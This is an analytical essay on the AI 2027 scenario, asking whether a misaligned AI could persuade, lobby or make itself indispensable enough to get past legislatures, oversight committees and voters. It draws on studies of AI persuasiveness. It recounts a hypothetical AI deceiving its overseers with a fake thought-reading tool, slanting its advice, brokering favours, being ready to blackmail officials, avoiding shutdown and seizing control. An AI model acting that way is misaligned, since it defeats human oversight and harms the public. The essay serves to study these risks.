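# Could a misaligned AI persuade, lobby and draft its way past institutional friction?

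## What is the dispute over AI 2027 and institutional friction?

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a forecast in the form of a story, in April 2025. The story starts with the clumsy AI assistants of that year, moves on to machines that do AI research better than people, and then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject, gains control of the world and wipes out humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, people catch the problem in time and stay in charge. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the scenario with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander reworked their text to make it readable. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Their stated goal was predictive accuracy, and they recommend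 neither ending.

Much of the argument since then has been about how fast AI will improve. The dispute over institutions is about whether, if AI does become as capable as AI 2027 describes, legislatures, courts, agencies and voters would let it take over weapons programmes, factories and territory within about three years. Critics say institutional friction would get in the way. The term covers everything that makes a political, legal or administrative decision slower or less likely, namely the agreement, work, waiting periods and formal authority it requires. One reply is that a capable enough AI could remove this friction itself.

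The question about institutions does not depend on the exact year the scenario begins. In a November 2025 note, the AI Futures Project explained that 2027 had been its single most likely year for human-level AI, and that its median estimates were somewhat later. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox wrote up in 2026, Kokotajlo put his median for the full automation of AI research at the end of 2028.

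### The race ending as a story about institutions

The leading American AI company in the AI 2027 scenario is the fictional OpenBrain, whose models are numbered from Agent-0 to Agent-5. Its Chinese rival is DeepCent.

Institutions do slow things down in the early chapters of AI 2027. The Department of Defense begins contracting with OpenBrain in late 2026, but its procurement process is slow. By February 2027 OpenBrain worries only about the White House, the one institution still able to stop it. In a margin note, the AI Futures Project rules out Congress and the courts because they are too slow, too divided or too deferential to the President, and too poorly informed. The White House can also help the company, for example by cutting red tape and overriding state laws. When OpenBrain's American competitors push for regulation in July 2027, they are too late, because the President already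 backs OpenBrain.

Real resistance comes in October 2027, when a whistleblower leaks a memo from OpenBrain's safety team to the *New York Times*. The memo is about Agent-4, OpenBrain's newest system, which does AI research better than any human and is secretly working against its makers. The team has found suspicious signs but no proof. Congress issues subpoenas, European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The White House responds by amending its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee, on which several government employees sit beside the company's leaders.

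In AI 2027, worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Less worried colleagues answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. The CEO proposes a compromise of extra safety training and better monitoring while work continues at almost full speed. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which leads to human extinction. In the slowdown ending, public pressure and the members' own fears lead two of them to vote differently, so the committee decides 6–4 against continued use, and humanity survives.

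AI 2027 shows humans making the case for Agent-4 but does not show Agent-4 lobbying for the vote it needs. When Wei Dai, a commenter on the scenario, asked why Agent-4 does not fight back in the slowdown ending, Kokotajlo suggested that it might be superb at AI research but not good enough at corporate politics to get its way. The AI Futures Project reprinted the exchange in a round-up of reactions a few weeks after the scenario came out.

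The main political maneuvering begins in November 2027 with Agent-5, which Agent-4 designs to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 can learn from OpenBrain's internal messages and email, and it is better at office politics than any group of humans. It makes sure that no evidence appears that would lead the Oversight Committee to slow down, and it produces plenty that would earn the committee's trust. One example is a fake tool for reading an AI's thoughts, which gives accurate results in every test case but falsely reports that the model's own thoughts are harmless. AI 2027 suggests that winning this trust takes no great feat of persuasion, because the committee had already decided that things were probably fine, nothing bad had happened since, and China was close behind. In return for more autonomy, Agent-5 offers, among other things, to lobby the government and help OpenBrain get through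 the bureaucracy, and the committee accepts. China then offers unprecedented concessions for a treaty to pause, and most of the American public wants to negotiate. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why anyone would stop while winning, and he agrees with them.

In the AI 2027 scenario, the most powerful members of Congress, cabinet-level officials and military leaders get access to Agent-5 in December. Almost all of them talk to it for hours every day. Within a few months most senior officials trust it as an adviser, and losing it would feel to them like losing a laptop and a best friend at once. Rivals who use it outcompete the officials who refuse. Agent-5 starts to slant its advice and broker favours, letting one politician know what another senator wants. It could perhaps stage a coup, but people might still manage to shut it down, and it values reliability above speed. So it mostly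 follows the rules, though it would blackmail an especially stubborn official if it were sure of not getting caught. AI 2027 calls this probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of keeping control.

In AI 2027, Agent-5 still needs permission for high-level decisions by mid-2028, but the authorities almost always grant it. It convinces the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while Chinese AIs tell Beijing the same about the United States. To speed up the arms build-up, both countries create special economic zones where an AI plans production and the government waives red tape. By the end of the year the zones are producing a million robots a month. In 2029 the American and Chinese systems settle their differences through a joint successor, Consensus-1, and more zones open around the world. In early 2030 Consensus-1 asks to expand into areas where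 people live and gets permission, and a few months later it releases biological weapons.

In AI 2027, humans keep formal authority almost until the end. Committees vote, presidents decide and agencies issue permits, but after October 2027 hardly anyone with the power to refuse does so. Critics find it hard to believe that so few would refuse.

### The case for friction

Alberto Romero, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, made the objection in his essay "Even God Can't Skip the Bureaucrats" (2025). He thinks highly of the scenario's first half, up to the end of 2026, apart from its treatment of China. He also accepts, for the sake of argument, that AI might come to beat the best humans at everything that doesn't require a body. But he thinks the scenario makes it look trivial to go from being able to do everything better than people to actually doing it in the world. Once intelligence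 is no longer the bottleneck, he argues, other things become the bottleneck, and frictions that used to be minor begin to matter.

He lists eight obstacles, three of which directly concern institutions. The political obstacle is that the people in charge will either panic and shut the project down in the name of national security or, which he thinks is more realistic, dismiss it as another amusing demo. The social obstacle is that mass unemployment would bring millions of people into the streets, and a government would find it easier to appease them than to fight them. The bureaucratic obstacle is the huge amount of paperwork needed to authorise a superintelligence. The other five are geopolitical, cultural, psychological, logistical and economic, and include workers' decades-old habits and the time it takes to manufacture robots.

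Romero anticipates the reply that an AI could lobby its way past these frictions. "You better lobby convincingly," he writes under the political heading, but after finishing the list he says that he does not believe it would work. Nobody, he argues, could "seamlessly turn a superintelligence into a fix for these frictions", or fix them personally "by lobbying convincingly and whatnot". He concedes that some items may turn out to be irrelevant and rests his case on the combination. His support is mostly historical. He cites the economist Robert Solow, who remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the scientist Roy Amara, who held that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. Both remarks fit technologies that spread only as people chose to adopt them. Neither Solow nor Amara had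 in mind a technology like Agent-5, which campaigns for its own adoption. Romero still expects the revolution to come, but later than in the scenario.

Max Harms makes a related point from the opposite camp. *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) is his signed piece for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about loss of control to AI. He agrees with most of the scenario and gives 2028 as his own most likely year for that loss, but he thinks the story runs too smoothly. It was built by repeatedly asking for the most plausible next step, which leaves out the surprises that occur in real years, such as chip tariffs, wars, criminal chief executives and unexpected acts of Congress. Some surprises, such as a hardware breakthrough, would speed AI up, but others, such as firm regulation, could slow it down by more. If a step should take six months, good luck can save at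 most six months, while bad luck can add years.

The AI Futures Project accepts this. Another critic wrote an alternative timeline in which a market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest delay AI into the next decade. In reply, the project supposed that each of these shocks had a 30% chance. Each would then be unlikely, so none would belong in a story made of likely steps. But at least one of the three would probably happen, with a chance of about 66% (1 − 0.7³) if they are independent. This is partly why the project's median dates are later than the dates in the story. Harms and the project therefore hardly differ on timing. Harms also says that regulation might slow AI down, which is a weaker claim than Romero's that the world's inertia is bound to do so.

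Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, supplied a third version. He expects progress to slow by itself as AI grows more important, partly because society will push back. Here the authors have a different defence, which is that the AI can outrun friction. They think the decisive burst of progress will take about a year and will happen mostly inside the company, before the public has much to react to. Leicht objects that companies need visible, successful products to keep money and political goodwill flowing. The authors answer that private demonstrations would satisfy investors for a year, and point to Safe Superintelligence, a start-up with a $30 billion valuation and no product. (Steve Newman disputes the speed itself, on the ground that one bottleneck in the research would be enough to spoil it.)

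Secrecy isn't enough for the AI, though, because it eventually needs things that people outside the company control, such as military contracts, land, factories and exemptions from the rules. In AI 2027's race ending, this happens at the end of 2027, and from then on the AI needs outside approval.

### Two versions of the reply

The strong version of the reply relies on superpersuasion, meaning persuasive ability well beyond that of the best humans and, at the extreme, the ability to convince nearly anyone of nearly anything. If an AI had it, people's refusals would no longer hold it back. Harms holds something close to this view, which makes him an awkward ally for Romero. He expects models of Agent-5's level to appear in 2028 and to use superpersuasion to enlist as many people as possible, especially leaders. He predicts that opponents will shrink to a minority and then go quiet for fear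 of ostracism. He even doubts that the AI would need special economic zones, since it might persuade people to let it build wherever it likes.

AI 2027, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, deliberately does not claim that a superintelligent AI could convince any human of anything, though its appendix on superpersuasion, Appendix O, does not rule this out. A footnote cites the "AI box" games, in which one person plays a confined AI and tries, by text alone, to persuade another to release it. Some gatekeepers have given in, although they only had to keep refusing to win. Both players are human and only a game is at stake, so the results are weak evidence of whether an AI could persuade a cabinet secretary. The AI Futures Project is unsure whether even a superintelligence would be capable of persuasion that strong against a typical person, and left it out of the plot.

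The appendix instead offers a weaker version, in which Agent-5 does ordinary corporate politics and lobbying very well. It can give better and earlier advice than any other lobbyist, and it predicts events better and reacts to them faster. Many important people already believe a plausible story about why it deserves trust, so it only has to supply supporting arguments and evidence. Officials also have other worries, including the opposition party, voters, jobs and China. The appendix closes with the boldest claim in the exchange, that the story would make sense as written even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics, lobbying, strategy and charisma as a typical corporate lobbyist.

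That sentence reduces only some of Agent-5's abilities. An Agent-5 that was only as charming as a human lobbyist would still be the best AI researcher in the world. It would still run as hundreds of thousands of copies with a shared memory, do each official's work faster than any staff could, and be able to point to a rival in Beijing. In the weak version, its influence comes mostly from these advantages and little from eloquence.

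The AI Futures Project took the same position when it responded to a discussion of the scenario on *Risky Business*, the podcast of the statistician Nate Silver and the psychologist Maria Konnikova, both serious poker players. Their strongest criticism concerned whether an AI could manipulate people effectively. Silver said that good poker players can keep others from manipulating them. Konnikova replied that this is easy in poker, where you know that everyone is working against you, but harder in ordinary life, where you have to stay open to alliances that really would benefit both sides. Silver answered that people can often spot a manipulator in ordinary life too, and gave the example of Governor Gavin Newsom of California, whom he considered too slick to be honest. The AI Futures Project noted that Newsom nevertheless seemed to be the leading contender for his party's next presidential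 nomination. Its main reply was that it had tried not to let the scenario depend on manipulation. It suspects that AI will be good at it, "but our big picture forecast doesn't change if it isn't".

Refuting superpersuasion would therefore not refute the weak version. But a defender of the weak version has to explain how an AI with ordinary powers of persuasion gets so many people to agree so quickly.

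### Four sources of friction and four routes round them

The term "friction" covers delays that have little in common, and a method that removes one may not affect another. This section therefore distinguishes four sources of delay.

One kind of institutional friction is agreement, the need for particular people to say yes. Political systems have many veto points, stages at which some person or body can stop a decision, and the Oversight Committee is one. Romero's panicking leaders and angry crowds also fall into this category.

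One source of friction is the work a decision takes even when nobody objects, such as writing the bill, answering the comments, filling in the application and arguing the case in court. Romero's joke about paperwork is about this kind of work, and the remedy in the joke is a second superintelligence.

Fixed time is delay set by a calendar, a legal waiting period or a physical process. Better arguments and faster drafting don't shorten it.

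Formal authority means that only a certain office can sign, order or permit something. In AI 2027, Agent-5 lacks this authority in 2028, so it still needs permission even though it is better informed than anyone in government.

The reply, for its part, bundles together four things that an AI might do.

| Route | How it would work | Friction it should remove | In the race ending |
|---|---|---|---|
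| Public opinion | The AI wins over voters, so that elected officials lose their reason to block it | Agreement | People come to like Agent-5 after its public release in 2028, and critics become the butt of jokes |
| Lobbying | The AI wins over the few officials who sit at veto points, through argument, information and favours | Agreement, and through it formal authority, since those officials can sign | Agent-5 manages the Oversight Committee and trades favours among senators |
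| Drafting and litigation | The AI writes the bills, rules, applications and court filings itself | Work; a court victory can also supply formal authority | Barely shown, apart from the offer to smooth OpenBrain's path through the bureaucracy |
| Indispensability | Officials come to depend on the AI's advice, approve what it recommends and cannot face removing it | Formal authority, which stays with the officials on paper | Senior officials use Agent-5 for hours a day and almost always accept its recommendations |

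The strong version depends on public opinion and lobbying, the two routes that work by changing minds. The weak version depends most on indispensability, and in lobbying it requires the AI to do only what human lobbyists already do. Drafting and litigation would help in either version, since a bill has to be written regardless of how its supporters were won over.

None of the routes directly reduces fixed time. An official who is persuaded by the AI or depends on it can shorten a wait only if a rule sets the wait and somebody has the power to waive that rule, as both governments do in the special economic zones. Even AI 2027 leaves some of this friction in place. In mid-2028, with Agent-5 instances working throughout the government, new medicines arrive every week and pass through the Food and Drug Administration faster than ever before, but the AI Futures Project still calls the pace "excruciatingly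 slow".

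## How persuasive are current AI systems in conversation?

Two of the four routes around institutional friction (public opinion and lobbying) work only if an AI can change people's minds. Researchers have tested this on tens of thousands of people. Almost all the experiments use typed conversations with members of the public, most of which last about 15 minutes or less.

### How a persuasion experiment works

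Participants read a policy statement, such as "the minimum wage should rise to $15 an hour", and rate their agreement from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns each of them to one of two groups. In one group, a human or AI persuader argues for a particular side. The control group usually chats with an AI about something neutral. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, in percentage points (pp). If the persuaded group finishes at 62 and the control group at 50, the effect is 12 pp.

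The control group is needed because people's answers shift a little whenever they answer the same question twice. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average at the start, so a large gap at the end almost certainly comes from the conversation.

An effect of 12 percentage points is an average. Everyone might have moved by 12 points, or one person in five by 60, so the figure does not mean that 12% of people changed sides. Unless researchers follow up later, they learn only what people think a few minutes after the conversation.

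### AI against human experts

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran the hardest test so far, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (June 2026, since revised). Most of the team work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. Between October 2025 and May 2026 they ran four experiments, each with a plan filed publicly in advance, and collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

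The first three experiments covered ten questions of British policy. The AI persuaders were leading models of the period, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to argue from facts and evidence. Nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The AI's effect was about 13 percentage points, larger than that of any of the five groups of human persuaders.

| Human persuaders | Who they were | Their effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
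|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 top performers from a persuasion contest with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 people who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 of the same debaters after eight hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
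| Professional canvassers | 19 fundraisers, typically with about 10,000 conversations behind them | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The researchers went to some trouble to help the humans. The debaters chose the ten topics by vote, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They also earned a bonus for each conversation that depended on how well they did relative to the AI. During the coaching they could argue with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their old conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. They came back with longer messages and about half as many factual claims again. Their results improved by only 1.0 pp, which could easily be chance. (The lead of 4.1 pp in the table comes from a comparison within one experiment. On the same basis the debaters had trailed by 6.0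 pp before the coaching.)

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated an effect for each of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments, because a few might have been unusually persuasive. The best, a coached debater, had an effect of 9.9 percentage points, 4.0 points below the AI's. Among listeners who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human.

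People can change a rating without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment used money. The researchers gave each participant a £1 bonus and the chance to donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence. The stake was small, since participants were giving away money they had just received, but the canvassers worked under the same conditions.

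### Speed, length and the number of claims

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. In the first experiment, its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the elite debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds.

In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues also tested a handicapped AI that waited about 92 seconds before each reply and kept its messages close to the debaters' average length. The handicap reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 4.2 percentage points, and its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6). The handicapped AI's conversations had just as many turns as the unrestricted AI's, so longer conversations don't explain the difference.

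To see what the long replies contained, the researchers counted the fact-checkable claims, true or false, that each persuader made per conversation, which they call claim density. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the handicapped one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect (R² = 0.89). After adjusting for it, the researchers could detect no remaining difference between people and machines. Listeners' ratings fit this explanation. The handicap lowered their ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each, nearly twice the drop in their ratings of enjoyment or of feeling understood.

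Hackenburg and colleagues suggest several reasons why making more claims might be more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, more claims may make it more likely that one touches on something the listener cares about, or listeners may take the quantity as a sign of a strong case. The data fit all of these explanations.

Accuracy seems to matter very little to persuasion. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation with whether listeners thought the persuader had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). But these listeners had no staff to check the claims and no opponent in the conversation to dispute them, whereas a minister or a parliamentary committee usually has both.

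Part of the gap in output also comes from typing. The human persuaders wrote 54 words in 95 seconds, or about 34 words a minute, whereas people talk at around 150. To keep AI-generated text out of the human replies, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and they stopped the human persuaders from typing while the listener was composing an answer. They acknowledge that these rules may have slowed people down. A lobbyist who meets an official in person doesn't face these limits and can leave behind a prepared briefing.

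### What makes one model more persuasive than another

In an earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) examined what makes a model persuasive. Their experiments involved 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The researchers varied the model, its training, its instructions and what it knew about the listener.

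Across all the models, each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training was associated with a gain in persuasiveness of about 1.6 percentage points. Among the commercial models alone, the researchers found no reliable gain from size. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, apparently of equal size and released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points, which is more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. That difference came from post-training, the stage at which a developer shapes how a model responds after it has learned from a mass of text.

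The team also tried post-training for persuasion. They trained a second model on more than 56,000 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would move the listener. At each turn, the persuader drafted at least a dozen replies and sent the one predicted to persuade most. This increased the persuasive effect of open models, which anyone can download and alter, by 2.3 pp. One small model rose from about 6 to about 9 pp, level with the older GPT-4o. A misaligned AI with many users could gather the same kind of feedback from its own conversations. It might not gain much, though, because the method added only about 0.6 pp to the commercial models, which their developers had already trained heavily.

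The instructions given to a model also affected how persuasive it was. When the researchers told a model to supply plenty of facts and evidence, the average effect was 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 when they told it only to be as persuasive as it could. Telling it to appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well than this plain instruction, as did telling it to use deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the other person's views before arguing.

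Giving the AI personal information about the listener, such as their age, party, ideology and reasons for their view, increased its persuasive effect by just 0.4 percentage points on average and never by as much as 1 point, although this is what many people fear most. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts this result with a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues, who found that messages matched to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive. Neither study tested an AI with anything close to the access of Agent-5 in AI 2027, which can read OpenBrain's internal messages and email before it makes its case.

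The settings that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers asked the newer GPT-4o for facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But when Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, it became slightly less accurate and no more persuasive. The falsehoods therefore look like a by-product of making so many claims rather than the reason the models persuade people.

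The team estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions could shift opinions by 15.9 percentage points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who had initially disagreed. Nearly 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate.

### Results that complicate the picture

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), an independent study from Yale University, compared chatbots with campaign advertisements in two experiments with 19,145 people. Support for letting immigrants without legal status pay in-state college tuition rose by 20 percentage points after a chat and by 13.5 after a video advertisement. These figures are shares of people, so they can't be compared with Hackenburg's averages on a 0–100 scale. The advertisement lasted no more than a minute, while the typical chat lasted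 seven turns, so the chatbot had far more time to make its case. An earlier study in a similar setting had found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion, which suggests that newer models have improved.

Chen and colleagues, however, found no overall gain from emphasizing information, even though they reused the exact instruction that had worked best in the 2025 study. The instruction seemed to help Claude and Grok, but it cut GPT-5's effect almost in half, from 20 to 11 points. Across 4,790 conversations, using sources and numbers had no detectable link with how far people moved. Calls to action, such as urging the listener to phone a representative, had the strongest link. The causation may run the other way, since a chatbot might call for action only when the listener already seems receptive.

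Because it used random assignment, the handicap experiment still shows clearly that long, fast replies persuade better. But the handicap reduced the replies' length, speed and number of claims all at once. The added persuasion may come from the claims, as Hackenburg and colleagues think, or from something else in a long, instant reply.

Claim density also doesn't explain what makes people act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models urged 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, with their own names and email addresses. Conversation with the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Of the eight strategies tested in the second experiment, supplying information about the issue was one of the best at changing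 opinions but the worst at getting signatures. The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who did not yet support the cause, and increased signing mainly among people who already did.

Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between effects on people's opinions and effects on their actions. With only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, they could have missed a moderate one. Still, the finding matters for institutions, which act only when somebody votes, signs or gives an order. An AI that is good at changing officials' opinions might be less good at getting them to act. An AI could also achieve a lot just by getting its existing allies to act.

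AI may also be able to persuade people in ways that don't depend on claims. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Sasaki and Inaba (2025) had 480 people in Japan discuss healthy eating with an AI persuader. Some of them were joined in the chat by a companion, a second AI that began as a sceptic. The human participants changed their attitudes more when the companion came round to the persuader's view halfway through, and less when it held out. Few people object to healthy eating, so this is an easy case. But an AI that runs as many copies could stage such agreement at will.

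### Does it work in speech?

Officials do much of their business by talking, and the evidence on spoken AI is thin. In the largest experiment so far, 616 people in Britain talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026, *The AI's Poker Face*). They rated their views on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers assigned the model a position in some conversations but did not tell it to persuade anyone. When it argued that feminism had not gone far enough, opinions moved towards that view by 0.96 points relative to the control group, or about 10 points on a 100-point scale. When it argued the opposite, opinions moved the other way by 0.38 points. Even with no assigned position, the model shifted people by 0.37 points towards "not far enough".

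The model flattered and reassured its listeners in nearly every conversation. Frantzi and colleagues found that this made people feel they agreed with the model more and rate it as more persuasive, but had no detectable connection with how much their opinions changed. People may therefore be poor judges of when an AI is influencing them. The experiment tested one topic and one model, since retired, and did not compare spoken conversations with typed ones.

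*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) includes a group of 24 people who exchanged audio messages with an AI. The AI changed their views more than the control conversations did, but they could also read a transcript during the conversation.

AI can persuade by voice, but none of these experiments compares it with human experts in speech. Its lead over them may be smaller there because a debater can talk just as fast. A 294-word reply takes about two minutes to say aloud, so most of the AI's advantage in output would disappear. Some might remain, since the AI would still need no time to think or look things up. Hackenburg and colleagues note that rapport and personal standing may count for more face to face, although other research has found that video adds little to the persuasive power of text.

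### How long the change lasts

The expert comparison followed up with its participants in September 2026. In the first three experiments, 2,782 people rated the same policy questions again after a median of 10 months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversation, and this time neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what they gave.

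The follow-up was not part of the original plan, and about three in ten participants in the opinion experiments did not answer it. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. The models and topics differ, but the two results suggest that the effect fades steadily rather than changing most people's minds for good.

How much it matters that persuasion fades depends on the decision. In AI 2027, the AI has to win only one vote of the Oversight Committee, and a member who later has second thoughts cannot take that vote back. If a policy needed support through several elections or budgets, the AI would have to persuade people repeatedly.

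### Is there a ceiling?

These results fall far short of superpersuasion, which would mean convincing nearly anyone. After talking to leading models for 14 minutes, about half of the people who had opposed a position still did not support it. Opinions about well-known politicians are harder to shift than opinions about policy. In an experiment during the 2024 American presidential race, a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, according to a summary by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. Similar chatbots had larger effects in Canada and Poland.

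A much more capable AI could gain only so much by writing more, because people have to read it all. Six replies of 294 words come to about 1,760 words, which takes an ordinary reader around seven minutes, half of a typical conversation. The AI could perhaps double its output before people ran out of time to read. Each extra claim also adds less. In the expert comparison, the persuasive effect rose with the logarithm of claim density, so each doubling added about the same amount. The handicap experiment implies about 2.6 percentage points per doubling (4.2 points for the step from 12 claims to 37). If that pattern held, going from 37 claims to 74 would add less than 3 points. On this rough calculation, sheer volume won't produce superpersuasion in a single conversation.

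A better persuader would therefore have to choose better things to say. At equal length and speed, the AI only tied with well-prepared debaters, which suggests that its breadth of knowledge did not make each sentence more convincing. We can't tell from that result what a system far more skilled than the debaters could do with the same 50 words. The 2025 study mentions communication theories that propose hard psychological limits on how far people can be persuaded, but it leaves open where any such limit lies.

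Applying these results to officials is harder still. The participants were paid volunteers who typed to strangers about issues they would never have to decide, and researchers did not specifically recruit legislators, judges or civil servants for any of the experiments. Many people would not sit through such a conversation unpaid. Officials usually know more about the issue, have heard the other side and are accountable for what they do. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among listeners who already knew a lot about the topic (5.4 percentage points) than among those who knew little (7.0 points).

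Other differences would favour the AI. In the race ending, officials consult Agent-5 for hours every day and have reason to trust it because its earlier advice worked. Hackenburg and colleagues say future work should test whether repeated conversations sustain or increase the effect. If they do, the fading over ten months would matter much less, since an adviser in daily use could keep renewing its influence.

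## Could AI persuasion move public opinion enough to change what governments do?

The people in the persuasion experiments had agreed to a conversation and were paid for it. Outside the experiments, most people never have that conversation. To change what a government does, a persuasive AI would have to reach a large part of the public, hold its attention and change people's views until politicians make a decision. Those politicians would also have to care what the people it persuaded think.

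### From one conversation to a whole country

A country's average opinion shifts by roughly the share of people reached multiplied by the effect on each of them. In the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, the effect of one conversation with the AI fell from 12.9 percentage points immediately afterward to 1.9 points about ten months later. If 10% of adults had one such conversation, the national average would move by about 1.3 points (0.10 × 12.9), and about 0.2 points would remain ten months later.

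| Share of adults who have one conversation | National shift at once (pp) | Ten months later (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 6.5 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 12.9 | 1.9 |

These figures are probably too high for a single conversation, because they are calculated as if the whole public were as persuadable as paid volunteers and heard nothing from the other side. But they also leave out the effect of people passing the argument on to friends.

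Repetition could matter as much as reach. Suppose the same 10% of adults talk to the AI once a month. In the 2025 study of what makes AI persuasive, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month. If each new conversation only restores the effect to its original size, the effect on those people would vary between about 5 and 13 points, and the national average would stay between 0.5 and 1.3 points away from where it started. But if each conversation adds its full effect to whatever is left of the earlier ones, ten monthly conversations would move the people reached by more than 30 points and the national average by more than 3. The latest conversation would contribute 12.9 points, the one before it about 5, and each of the eight older ones at least 1.9.

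We don't know which of these is closer to the truth. AI 2027 describes people using one assistant daily for years, and no study has measured how that affects a person's opinions.

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that pieces of digital content differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are, so reach may matter more than persuasiveness.

### Experiments on voters

Lin, Rand, Pennycook and colleagues published the best-known test of AI persuasion on voters in *Nature* in December 2025. Two months before the 2024 American election, about 2,300 people each exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points on a 0–100 scale, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary in the same issue. About a third of the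 effect remained a month later. Rand told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect", though larger than he would expect from campaign advertisements.

*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points in experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles. The effects were much smaller in the US presidential race, where the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters by 1.51 points and the pro-Harris chatbot had an effect of 3.9 points. In Massachusetts, where the researchers tested persuasion on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effect again reached double digits.

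These differences suggest that opinions move more easily when they are less settled. Most Americans had made up their minds about Trump long before 2024, while few had probably thought hard about psychedelics. A misaligned AI might therefore shift public opinion fairly easily on the questions that matter most to its goals, such as how to license data centres or verify a treaty on AI. But few people base their vote on such questions, so shifting opinion on them puts less pressure on politicians.

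*Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* (Myers and Rosenbluth, 2025) reports that about 1 in 10 voters in Canada and Poland, and 1 in 25 in the United States, said the conversation had moved them from not supporting the chatbot's candidate to supporting that candidate. If such a chatbot reached 10% of voters, it would win over about 1% of the electorate at the Canadian and Polish rate and 0.4% at the American rate. That could decide a very close election if the conversations happened just before polling day.

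Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the journal's press release on the study, warns that the effects might not carry over to real political environments. Vargiu and Nai add that people outside an experiment can ignore the chatbot, and that many other messages compete for their attention.

### Getting voters to talk

Campaign research gives good reason to take this warning seriously. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2017), the political scientists Kalla and Broockman pooled 40 field experiments in which campaigns contacted some voters and left others alone. The average effect on which candidate people chose in a general election was zero. Kalla and Broockman then ran nine experiments of their own, which increased the statistical evidence on personal contact tenfold, and the average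 effect was again zero.

Some campaigns do better than that average. *What Campaigns Need to Know About the Difficulty of Persuading* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) describes how the canvassing organisation Working America ran experiments early in a campaign to find out which voters were persuadable. In one state, canvassing those voters produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than relying on polls and intuition would have. An AI that held millions of conversations could run such experiments continuously if it could observe the results.

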